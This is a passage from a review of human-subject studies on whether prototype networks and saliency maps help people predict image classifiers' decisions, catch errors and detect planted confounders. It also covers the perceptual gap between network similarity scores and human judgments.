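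The decision experiment left out ProtoTree because its branching path did not fit the format. For each of the other five networks, a participant saw a photograph and the ten prototypes that responded to it most strongly, in order of strength. Each prototype came with the matching region of the photograph, its class number and a score relative to the strongest prototype, which was set at 100%. Numbers replaced the class names, which HIVE had also hidden. The participant then had to say which class the network had chosen.

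Over 607 of these displays, the results were:

| Network | How it differs from ProtoPNet | Network's choice named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | – | 96.0% |
| TesNet | Pushes the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to each other | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Lets the pieces of a prototype shift position | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | Adds penalties meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow | 85.4% |
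| ProtoPool | Shares prototypes between classes | 48.8% |

Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people can generally understand how all of these networks except ProtoPool reach a decision. ProtoPNet's 96.0% is far above its 54.5% in HIVE's distinction task, where the network also always chose the true class. Most of the difference probably comes from the scores and the ranking, which HIVE left out.

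### Does anyone need to look at the patches?

A participant could do very well in this experiment without looking at the pictures. If six of the ten prototypes belong to class 17, with relative scores totaling 450, and four belong to class 42, with scores totaling 280, the answer is class 17 whatever the patches show. The instructions nearly recommended this method. They said that the AI would choose according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes were, and that participants would be paid only if they did sufficiently better than random guessing.

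For ProtoPNet, the tally is almost certain to predict the network's decision. The network itself adds up similarity scores, and dividing them all by the highest one does not change which class has the largest total. As long as prototypes count about equally towards their own classes and hardly at all towards others, the tally gives the decision that the network would make with those ten prototypes alone. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which that decision matched the full network's. A short program that computes the tally without analysing the photographs should therefore score close to 100%.

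People's opinions of the patches also suggest that they were using the numbers. In a separate experiment by the same team, people accepted only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, so they probably could not have predicted 96% of the decisions from the comparisons alone.

ProtoPNet does decide by adding up scores, and the team tested the patches and the matches separately. The 96.0% is good evidence that this last step is easy to follow. It is much weaker evidence that people understand why the network gave a particular wing a high score, which they would need to know to predict the network's answer for a new photograph. A simple control would show another group the class numbers and scores without any pictures. If that group also reached 96%, the patches would be contributing nothing to the result.

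On CUB, the filter matters little for ProtoPNet, which usually reaches the same decision with ten prototypes as with all of them. It matters much more for ProtoPool, which reaches the same decision only 12% of the time with ten of its 202 prototypes and 39% of the time with 100. The 48.8% therefore covers only the 12% of cases in which ten prototypes are enough. In the other 88%, the ten strongest prototypes lead to a different class from the one the network chose, so someone who read the display correctly would give the wrong answer.

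Even on the remaining cases, a tally is harder with ProtoPool because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes. The display listed the top three classes for each prototype, so ten prototypes could point to as many as 30 classes. Sharing prototypes gives people fewer patches to learn but makes each decision harder to trace. Davoodi and colleagues blame this sharing for the low score, which seems right.

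The published results do not separate the network's correct decisions from its wrong ones. Most were probably correct, since the researchers trained the networks to at least 70% accuracy on birds and cars and 90% on the ImageNet animals (ProtoPool reached only 49.5% on cars). The split would matter less here than in the agreement task, because a tally predicts correct and wrong decisions equally well. A person who scores 96% by tallying has therefore learned nothing about which decisions to reject.

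### Guessing a class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues showed 15 people the prototype images for a class, without any numbers, and asked which of ten classes the images belonged to. The classes were everyday ones from ImageNet, such as snowmobiles, so participants needed no expertise. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

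ProtoTree does badly because most of its prototypes do not belong to any one class. The first few prototypes on a path only divide the images into broad groups. On the path to "snowmobile", the researchers thought the prototypes looked more like an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

The same participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be totally useful for identifying the class. This is compatible with the 98% figure, because one good patch is enough to answer correctly. For example, two of ProtoPNet's ten snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle, and anyone who sees those can ignore the three that show background.

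This is a looser test than forward prediction, since people saw no new photograph and had no output to predict. It measures whether the patches look like the class, and a confounded network could pass it easily. If a network recognised snowmobiles only by the snow, its prototypes would all show snow, and a person choosing among ten everyday classes would probably still say "snowmobile". The usefulness ratings may be more relevant to debugging, because a prototype that nobody finds useful for identifying the class is worth checking for a confounder.

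### Predicting without an explanation in view

Showing people an explanation of the decision they have to predict risks giving away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that some explanations include the predicted probability, which makes the task trivial. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the extreme example of a heatmap that merely encodes the prediction, which would let people score perfectly without learning anything about the model. Both teams therefore let people study explanations for some examples and tested them on others.

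Hase and Bansal worked with text and tables instead of images. Their models judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, or whether a person in a census-style table earned more than $50,000 a year. One of the five explanation methods was a prototype model inspired by ProtoPNet. This model compares a whole sentence or table row with stored training examples and predicts the class of the closest one. The explanation shows that example and up to six words or table entries that contributed most to the match.

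The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again, so the change in their score measured what they learned from the explanations. The model's correct and incorrect predictions were equally common, so a participant who always gave the true answer would match the model only half the time.

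The prototype explanations did not help. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points from an average starting level of 69.7%, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. The test may have disadvantaged all the methods, because participants could not look back at the examples and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

Prototypes did better in a counterfactual test. People saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and had to say what the model would predict for the edited version. In the second round they also saw an explanation, but only of the original prediction. In one item, the model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. The prototype explanation picked out "but" and "funny", which the edit kept, so a reader could infer that the prediction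 would stay positive. With prototypes or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, five of six responses to this item were correct, compared with three of six before the explanations.

Overall, prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6. Someone looking for a confounder has to make the same kind of prediction, such as whether the network would still classify a bird as an auklet if the blue square were gone. The result is encouraging but fragile, because the paper's two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. Only two did, the other being LIME's gain of 11.3 points on tabular data. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation higher.

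### When saliency maps teach people the rule

Colin and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on images. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each method and task. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images shown without maps. Each participant did this three times. The five examples stayed available during each test, which avoided the memory problem.

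Each of the three tasks had two classes. In the first, the researchers trained a network on biased photographs of huskies and wolves to make it rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet network often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the networks' predictions were wrong, so a person who just named the animal correctly would score 50%.

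The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the methods. The plain gradient map marks the pixels whose values most affect the class score, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. The control map highlights whatever is visually striking and does not use the network.

| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
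| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in predicting the network's decisions by about 21 points on the huskies and wolves. This is strong evidence that a saliency map can help people understand a confounded network, because they had to apply what they had learned to new images without maps. The control map did not help, so the gain did not come from just having a heatmap.

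The plain gradient map and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the leaves, while Grad-CAM's smaller gain was not significant. The researchers suggest that the best method depends on the size of the cue. Grad-CAM's coarse cells can highlight a snowy background but are too big to pick out a leaf's veins or edge.

None of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped with the foxes. They attribute this to the weakness Rudin had criticised, that a map shows which part of an image a network used but not what it detected there. People who know that the background matters can see whether it is snow or grass, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't tell them what about the ear matters. In support of this, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this pattern rests on only three tasks, and the fox task differs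 from the other two in many ways.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding pictures of the missing "what" helps people on the same three tasks. The method finds recurring patterns in an ordinary network's internal responses and illustrates each one with crops from training images, so its explanations look somewhat like ProtoPNet's. A heatmap also shows where each pattern occurs. People who learned with CRAFT averaged 94.5% on the huskies and wolves, 12 points more than with Grad-CAM, and 86.1% on the leaves. On the foxes they averaged 52.2%, less than people who saw no explanation. Either the crops do not make the relevant feature of a fox visible, or the network's mistakes on foxes follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

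People still averaged 84.8% on the huskies and wolves when they saw only the crops, without the heatmaps. This is the best hint from these studies that patches of training images can teach people a network's faulty rule. None of the studies tested ProtoPNet itself in the same way, by showing people its patches and scores while they learned and hiding both when they had to predict.

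## How do people fare with saliency maps or example images from ordinary networks?

HIVE's weak results for Grad-CAM are typical. In other experiments with ordinary classifiers, saliency maps rarely helped people catch wrong predictions and helped only a little with finding confounders. Photographs from the training set helped in some experiments and did harm in others, depending on which photographs people saw and how similar the classes were.

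Software can find similar training photographs using any trained classifier, not just a prototype network. It runs the classifier on a new photograph, compares the resulting vector with those of the training photographs, and displays the closest ones. Researchers can therefore choose the form of an explanation, such as a heatmap or a set of examples, separately from the network's architecture. Most comparisons between prototype networks and Grad-CAM change both the form and the architecture at once.

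### Heatmaps and wrong predictions

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told 150 Mechanical Turk workers that a network had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to guess which wrong label it had given. The workers saw the true label and chose between the network's answer and four labels drawn at random from the other ImageNet classes. Some also saw five heatmaps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's output. In the better controlled of two experiments, separate groups judged the same 200 photographs with and without the maps. People with maps guessed right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for people without them.

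Accuracy fell from 84% without maps to 66% with them when the network had confused two things that look alike. People without maps could choose the option that most resembled the object, and the maps may have led them away from this sensible strategy. Accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, when the network had apparently relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture contained no curtain. Heatmaps should help most with such errors, since they are the most like a confounder, but only 18 of the 200 photographs showed them. Seeing five maps at once may also have confused people, so the result doesn't show how well any single method works.

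Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested one explanation at a time on the agreement task. They recruited 320 people without special expertise through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and half judged dogs of 120 breeds. Each half had five groups of about 32 people, and each group saw a different display. Before each question, everyone saw a definition of the label and three random training photographs of that class. They then saw a new photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence score. One group saw nothing more. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and the fifth also saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the new photograph, as measured by the network's own vectors.

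| Added to the label and confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three closest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Every group saw random examples of the class, so the first two rows compare examples alone with examples plus a heatmap, which HIVE did not do. Adding the Grad-CAM heatmap made no noticeable difference.

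Adding the closest photographs raised accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNet, about two standard errors, but lowered it by 4.5 points on dogs. When a network mislabels an everyday object, even the closest photograph of the wrong class often looks different from the image being classified. For a mislabeled dog, though, that photograph may show a nearly identical breed, which makes the wrong label look right.

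The dog scores are worse than they seem, because a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the images, and half of these errors were on images the researchers had altered slightly to cause mistakes.

Heatmaps appear more helpful when the altered images are excluded and the rest are weighted by how often such cases occur. On ImageNet, people then scored 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. With any of the three kinds of heatmap, they scored 6 to 8 points above an automatic rule that accepts any label over a fixed confidence threshold. However, one kind is made without the classifier and contains no information about the network's reasoning, so it probably helped by drawing attention to the main object. On unaltered dog photographs, people did best with the closest examples, scoring 82.9%, so the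 harm in the table comes mainly from the altered photographs.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw the closest examples averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups are very small, but lay people also did better with the closest examples than with Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM adds so little to a confidence score partly because of how these networks compute class scores. A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Before negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM values across the grid add up to this class score, apart from a constant. The heatmap shows how the score is distributed over the image, so it is not independent evidence that the score is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) makes this point about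 class activation maps, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. It also reports that saliency maps changed when a classifier moved between hospitals but did not identify its individual errors.

### Which examples to show

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether marking the matching parts helps. They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, without learned prototypes. Each classifier finds the 50 training photographs closest to the new photograph, re-ranks them by how well five pairs of patches match, and predicts the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of these photographs with boxes around the matching patches. The two classifiers differ in how they pair the patches.

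For comparison, other people saw predictions from a plain ResNet-50 with no explanation, or from a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which skips the re-ranking and shows whole photographs. About 60 people saw each display. Each person judged 30 predictions on CUB, and half of all the predictions shown were correct. Everyone also saw the confidence score and six photographs of the predicted species.

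| Display | Accepted correct predictions | Rejected wrong predictions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| kNN, closest photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, photographs with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, photographs with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

(The 96.3% and 50.3% follow from other published averages.)

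Plain nearest neighbours made people more trusting. They accepted nearly all the correct predictions but caught fewer errors than people who saw no explanation. The boxes marking matched parts made people less trusting. When the researchers hid the boxes but kept the photographs, average accuracy fell by 4.0 points for CHM-Corr and 3.5 for EMD-Corr. Because the classifier stayed the same, this is the best evidence in these studies that seeing matched parts helps people judge predictions. The researchers suggest that the boxes may have helped because some fell on the background, which made people doubt the match.

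The result did not carry over to ImageNet, where the boxes made no significant difference and people who saw no explanation did best, at 81.6%. But those people were judging a different network's errors, which may have been easier to judge.

The group without explanations scored 65.5% on CUB, higher than any balanced accuracy in HIVE, where the best display reached 64.0%. The two studies used different networks, photographs and participants, and people in the newer study had to pass a short test first. Still, a confidence score and a few photographs of the species may help people as much as any of the explanations in HIVE.

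Even the gain from the boxes could disappear in practice, because CHM-Corr is less accurate than the plain network (83.3% against 85.8%). If people accepted and rejected predictions at the rates in the table, about 90% of the predictions they accepted would be correct with either system. The researchers also tried letting the classifier decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. On CUB, this raised or lowered accuracy by less than one point for every system.

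Changing which examples people saw had a larger effect in *PCNN*, where Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the same classifier, which was right on 88.6% of CUB test photographs. One group of 33 lay people saw the five closest training photographs from the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one photograph from each of the network's five most probable species. The second group rejected more of the wrong predictions (49.3%, compared with 22.3%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (79.8%, compared with 91.0%).

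Balanced accuracy rose from 56.6% with the first display to 64.5% with the second. The paper's averages differ slightly (54.6% and 64.6%), perhaps because the first group saw unequal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. Over 1,000 ordinary predictions, the second display would catch about 31 more errors but reject about 99 more correct answers. It is therefore the better choice only if missing an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

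The first display is weak because it shows only the predicted species. If the network mistakes one tern for another, five photographs of the wrong tern will all look right, and a person who doesn't know that a similar species exists has little reason to object. ProtoPNet's display in HIVE's agreement task had the same limitation, since its patches all came from the predicted species. Adding patches from the runner-up classes would not require a new network.

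*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) also focuses on selection, picking examples that represent the predicted class well even if they are less similar to the photograph being classified. Their average distance from the photograph was 6.87, compared with 4.92 for plain nearest neighbours. The advantage of examples over heatmaps may extend beyond images. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites results in which people working with census records and short biographies did better with nearest neighbours than with highlighted features. On the census records, people did worse with highlighted features than with no AI help.

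### Planting a fault for people to find

A saliency map that doesn't help people judge single predictions could still show them that a network relies on the wrong part of an image. To test this, researchers deliberately build a known fault into a network.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the backgrounds in photographs of ten dog breeds so that each breed always appeared in the same kind of scene. Beagles stood in a canyon, Chihuahuas in front of a blue sky and Great Pyrenees in snow. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures could recognise a breed from the scenery alone. In a related test with birds and dogs, a network trained the same way classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that usually appeared there.

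The researchers then asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the network's label and a saliency map for each. They rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The test photographs also had the planted backgrounds, so most of the labels should have been right and the maps were the main clue.

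With plain gradient maps, people gave the normal network an average rating of 3.9 and the confounded one 2.4. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.8 and 2.0. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, people rated the confounded network slightly higher than the normal one, at 3.1 against 2.8.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective networks with the maps. That conclusion seems too harsh for two of the three methods. Most people who rated the confounded network said that the map did not highlight the part they had expected, which is the right reason to doubt the network. But the study had no group without maps, so the odd scenery alone may have made people suspicious. People more firmly rejected other faulty networks, such as one trained on random labels, mainly because they could see that the labels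 were wrong.

A follow-up two years later added the missing control group and asked whether people can find a cue that nobody has told them about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three cues: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They planted and checked each fault as follows:

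1. Choose one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty, and add the cue to its training images.
2. Train a network on the altered collection.
3. Take images that lack the cue and that the network assigns to other classes, add the cue to them, and count how many switch to the chosen class.

If 90 of 100 images switch, the network's "spurious score" is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network confounded if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores for all cues and classes were below 0.1. The check is needed because a network trained on images with an added cue may not use that cue.

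They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some of the people about possible false cues. The displays were SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV scores, or the predictions alone. Influential images are the training images whose removal would most change the network's error on the image in question. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with sample images. The median ratings were:

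| Display | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Confounded network, no warning | Confounded network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the confounded network, and only when they had a warning. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. However, 3 is the middle of the scale, so the median tester was undecided and had not found the fault. People who saw influential images, the display most similar to ProtoPNet's patches, gave the two networks the same rating.

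TCAV's success with a warning is less impressive than it looks, because the method can only test for a cue that someone has already thought of and collected images of.

Saliency maps can also cause false alarms. The researchers compared maps with an ideal one that highlights only the planted tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dogs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 for the confounded network and 0.73 for the normal network, which did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. For the blurred background, even the confounded network's maps scored only 0.30.

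These results seem to conflict with those of Colin and colleagues, whose participants learned from Grad-CAM that a network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Half of the husky-wolf network's predictions were wrong, so participants had errors to make sense of, and they could easily name the background as a cue. Adebayo's testers had to notice a problem in a network whose answers mostly looked fine, which is closer to what a company does when it checks a classifier before using it.

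### One form, several architectures

The displays in these studies and in HIVE can be sorted by what people see and by whether the network uses it to decide:

| What people see | Explanation added to an ordinary network | Explanation built into the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad | BagNet |
| Whole training photographs | Three closest photographs | kNN |
| Patches or matched parts | EPIC | ProtoPNet, CHM-Corr |

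*ProDG*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), separates form from architecture even further than their earlier method EPIC. It gives a trained network prototypes without using any photographs. Like EPIC, it transforms each vector z in the last grid with a matrix U and cancels the change in the class weights W, here with the transpose Uᵀ:

(W · Uᵀ) · (U · z) = W · z

The class scores and accuracy stay the same, for example 78.7% on CUB for a ResNet-50. An image generator then draws pictures that activate one number in the new vector strongly and the others weakly. These pictures, with the relevant region marked, serve as the prototypes that people see.

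The equation guarantees that ProDG leaves the predictions unchanged, but not that people will recognise in a picture what the network responds to. The pictures play no part in the prediction. People looking for confounders could also miss them, because a generator may struggle to draw things unlike its training data, as Borycki and colleagues acknowledge. A particular hospital's tag could easily be one of those things.

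In the ProDG user study, people chose the set of prototypes that belonged to an ImageNet photograph over a random set 73% of the time, and they did less well on birds. Participants also said which explanations they preferred, but they were not asked to judge whether predictions were right, so the study does not show whether ProDG helps people catch errors.

Someone judging a single prediction can respond only to what is on the screen, so the form of the explanation and the choice of examples should matter more than the architecture. The experiments that kept the classifier fixed support this: hiding the boxes lowered scores by up to four points, and showing alternative species more than doubled the share of errors that people caught. The architecture still matters indirectly because it determines which errors the network makes. None of these studies directly tested its effect by showing people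 patches from a prototype network and an ordinary one in the same layout. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) made a closely controlled comparison of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for bird photographs, but it used mock-ups, so it cannot show whether real explanations expose real errors.

The architecture matters more when people try to repair a network. A ProtoPNet computes its decision by adding up its prototypes' scores, so deleting a prototype can change the answer, whereas deleting a photograph from a display of nearest neighbours does not change an ordinary network.

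## Do patches that the network calls similar look similar to people?

Patches that a prototype network scores as similar often do not look similar to people. This mismatch, called the perceptual gap, matters because people have to check the patches themselves. Anyone can confirm that scores of 2.40 and 0.69 add up to 3.09, but they have to judge by eye whether a sparrow's head should have scored 2.40.

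Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Showing a match without the reason for it helps only users who can see the likeness. Other users would have to make sense of the vectors the network compares, which come from convolutional layers that nobody can interpret.

The requirement fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look different or a low score to patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one experiment on each failure, using CUB and ProtoPNets with three kinds of convolutional layers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19). They changed the images in ways that people can barely see and assumed that an altered photograph still looks like the original. They did not ask anyone to rate patches.

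"Exactly when" is a very strict standard, and two people comparing birds would probably not meet it either. A single counterexample breaks the rule, but for debugging it matters more how often the rule fails and whether the user would notice.

### A head on a stomach

The first experiment starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels to increase

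(average similarity in the target cells) − (average similarity in the original cells)

where the target cells might cover the stomach. It takes 40 small steps, and no pixel may end up more than 8 levels from its original value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People can't see a change of that size.

In the published examples, the head prototype ended up matching the stomach with a higher score than it had for the head. The network still classified the birds correctly, so a user would see a correct answer explained by a comparison between a stomach and a head.

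Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs per network, aiming at arbitrary places in the image. It worked for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The criterion for success was lenient, because they tried the five strongest prototypes for each photograph and needed to move only one.

The networks' class predictions are also vulnerable. When the researchers used noise of the same size to change the predicted class instead, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. They say the result is not very surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to carefully crafted noise. Someone debugging a bird classifier also has little reason to expect an attacker who changes the explanation but not the prediction.

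Random noise, which is more relevant to ordinary use, also moves prototypes. *OPAL* (2026) lists a stability score of 56.7 out of 100 for ProtoPNet on CUB, which is roughly the percentage of prototypes that stay on the same part of the bird despite random noise added to the photograph. ProtoPNet's consistency score, which measures whether a prototype matches the same part from one bird to the next, is 28.3. Both scores are computed automatically from labelled bird parts, so they show that matches shift between parts but not whether people would notice.

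The obvious countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain such noise. It cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34, and few people would accept a loss of about 20 points to protect the explanations. Adversarial training may work better in other domains. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports better generalisation, as well as more stable prototypes in a ProtoPNet for bird sounds.

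### A cue that people cannot see

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces in the image. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. This is closer than the first experiment to something that could happen by accident, for example if a dataset's photographs came from two sources.

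They then took test photographs from the compressed species and compared the network's responses to a compressed copy and an original copy of each, which look nearly the same to a person. In the published examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed copy scored far lower on the original. The top-ranked prototypes also generally differed between the two copies, so a user would get a different explanation for what looks like the same picture.

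Hoffmann and colleagues chose these examples because they worked, and they don't report an average drop in similarity. But the accuracy figures suggest the problem was widespread. The table also includes networks from a follow-up experiment, in which every training image had a 50% chance of compression, regardless of species.

| Convolutional layers | Half the species compressed in training: test images compressed the same way | Half the species compressed in training: original test images | Random compression in training: original test images |
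|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The first two columns are for the same networks, and only half of the test images differ between them. So the whole drop comes from the species whose images were compressed, where accuracy must have fallen by about 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to treat compression as a sign of certain species.

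Compression was a confounder here, like the blue square on the auklets, but nobody can see it. It still has to affect the network's predictions through the prototypes, as Bontempelli's team argued. But a person inspecting them would find ordinary heads and wings, because the traces of compression cover the whole photograph and hardly show in any patch.

The experiment also shows that agreeing about similarity is not enough. With a compressed photograph, the person and the network both treat the two heads as a good match, but the person relies on the plumage and the network relies at least partly on the compression. Hoffmann and colleagues require only that the person and the network agree about similarity, although their argument for this requirement assumes that both have the same reasons.

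Random compression during training made the scores much less erratic but did not completely remove the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their countermeasures as reducing accuracy, which somewhat overstates the loss from this one. Their ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs scored 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%, so the loss was at most 1.9 points. The higher figures in the first column of the table partly reflect the false cue. The method's main drawback is that someone has to suspect compression in advance.

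The team calls its paper a plea for caution and does not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. It considers the gap a minor problem for birds, where people easily notice an absurd match, and a more serious one for medical images, where they may not. It also suspects that other kinds of noise, such as speckle in ultrasound images, would have similar effects, but did not test this.

### Ratings of ordinary matches

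Neither experiment shows how often people and networks disagree about unaltered photographs. HIVE's participants provided some evidence on this when they rated similarity on a scale from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar).

For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and the network's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The scores therefore barely predict how similar a person would find the patches.

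The correlation may be low because the scores hardly varied. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation in which matches that may look quite different to a person score between 0.960 and 0.993. If most of the scores fell in such a narrow range, even people who broadly agreed with the network would produce a low correlation, because a four-point scale is too coarse to record differences of a few hundredths. Even so, a score of 0.96 for two patches that look unrelated to people is a mismatch, whatever the correlation.

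The evidence for ProtoPNet is much weaker. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable across photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings. They report a rank correlation of −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12), and conclude that there is a gap between the network's and people's judgments of similarity.

The negative correlations here probably indicate agreement between people and the network. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports "no significant negative correlation", which suggests that agreement would have produced a negative one. This makes sense if rank 1 is the prototype with the highest score, since people's ratings should then fall as the rank number rises. Both results therefore point towards agreement, and the one for the agreement task does so fairly strongly.

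The correlations are not significant because they rest on so little data. The p-values match those for ten data points, presumably the average rating at each of the ten ranks. With ten points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the −0.52 runs from −0.87 to +0.16, which covers everything from close agreement to slight disagreement. Averages also hide the scatter in individual ratings, so even a true value of −0.52 could go with poor agreement on any single match. Elhadri and colleagues' claim that HIVE revealed "a clear misalignment" between people and prototype networks is right about ProtoTree at most.

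### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues asked about similarity more directly and on a larger scale. They showed people two pairs of images at a time, each with a prototype and the region of a new photograph that it had matched. They asked which pair showed similar regions, and people could also answer "both" or "none". They used the prototypes that mattered most for the classification, and they outlined the region with the strongest response to avoid ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles.

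In a separate experiment, people saw only prototypes. They had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that this was a bird, a car or a lion because of that part. A prototype counted as good if it marked only relevant, identifying parts of the subject.

The first experiment covered 1,984 comparisons and the second 1,304. The table includes ACE, a method that groups similar patches without classifying anything. For ACE, a "match" is two patches from the same group.

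| Method | Prototypes accepted as meaningful | Matches accepted as similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

People rejected more than half of the matches for every method. This is most striking for TesNet, because nearly all of its prototypes made sense by themselves. If the prototypes in the two experiments were of similar quality, about half of TesNet's matches must have paired a sensible prototype with a region that people thought showed something else, even if every poor prototype also produced a poor match. Papers often present a new network with a gallery of attractive prototypes, but this is therefore poor evidence that the network's explanations will make sense on new photographs.

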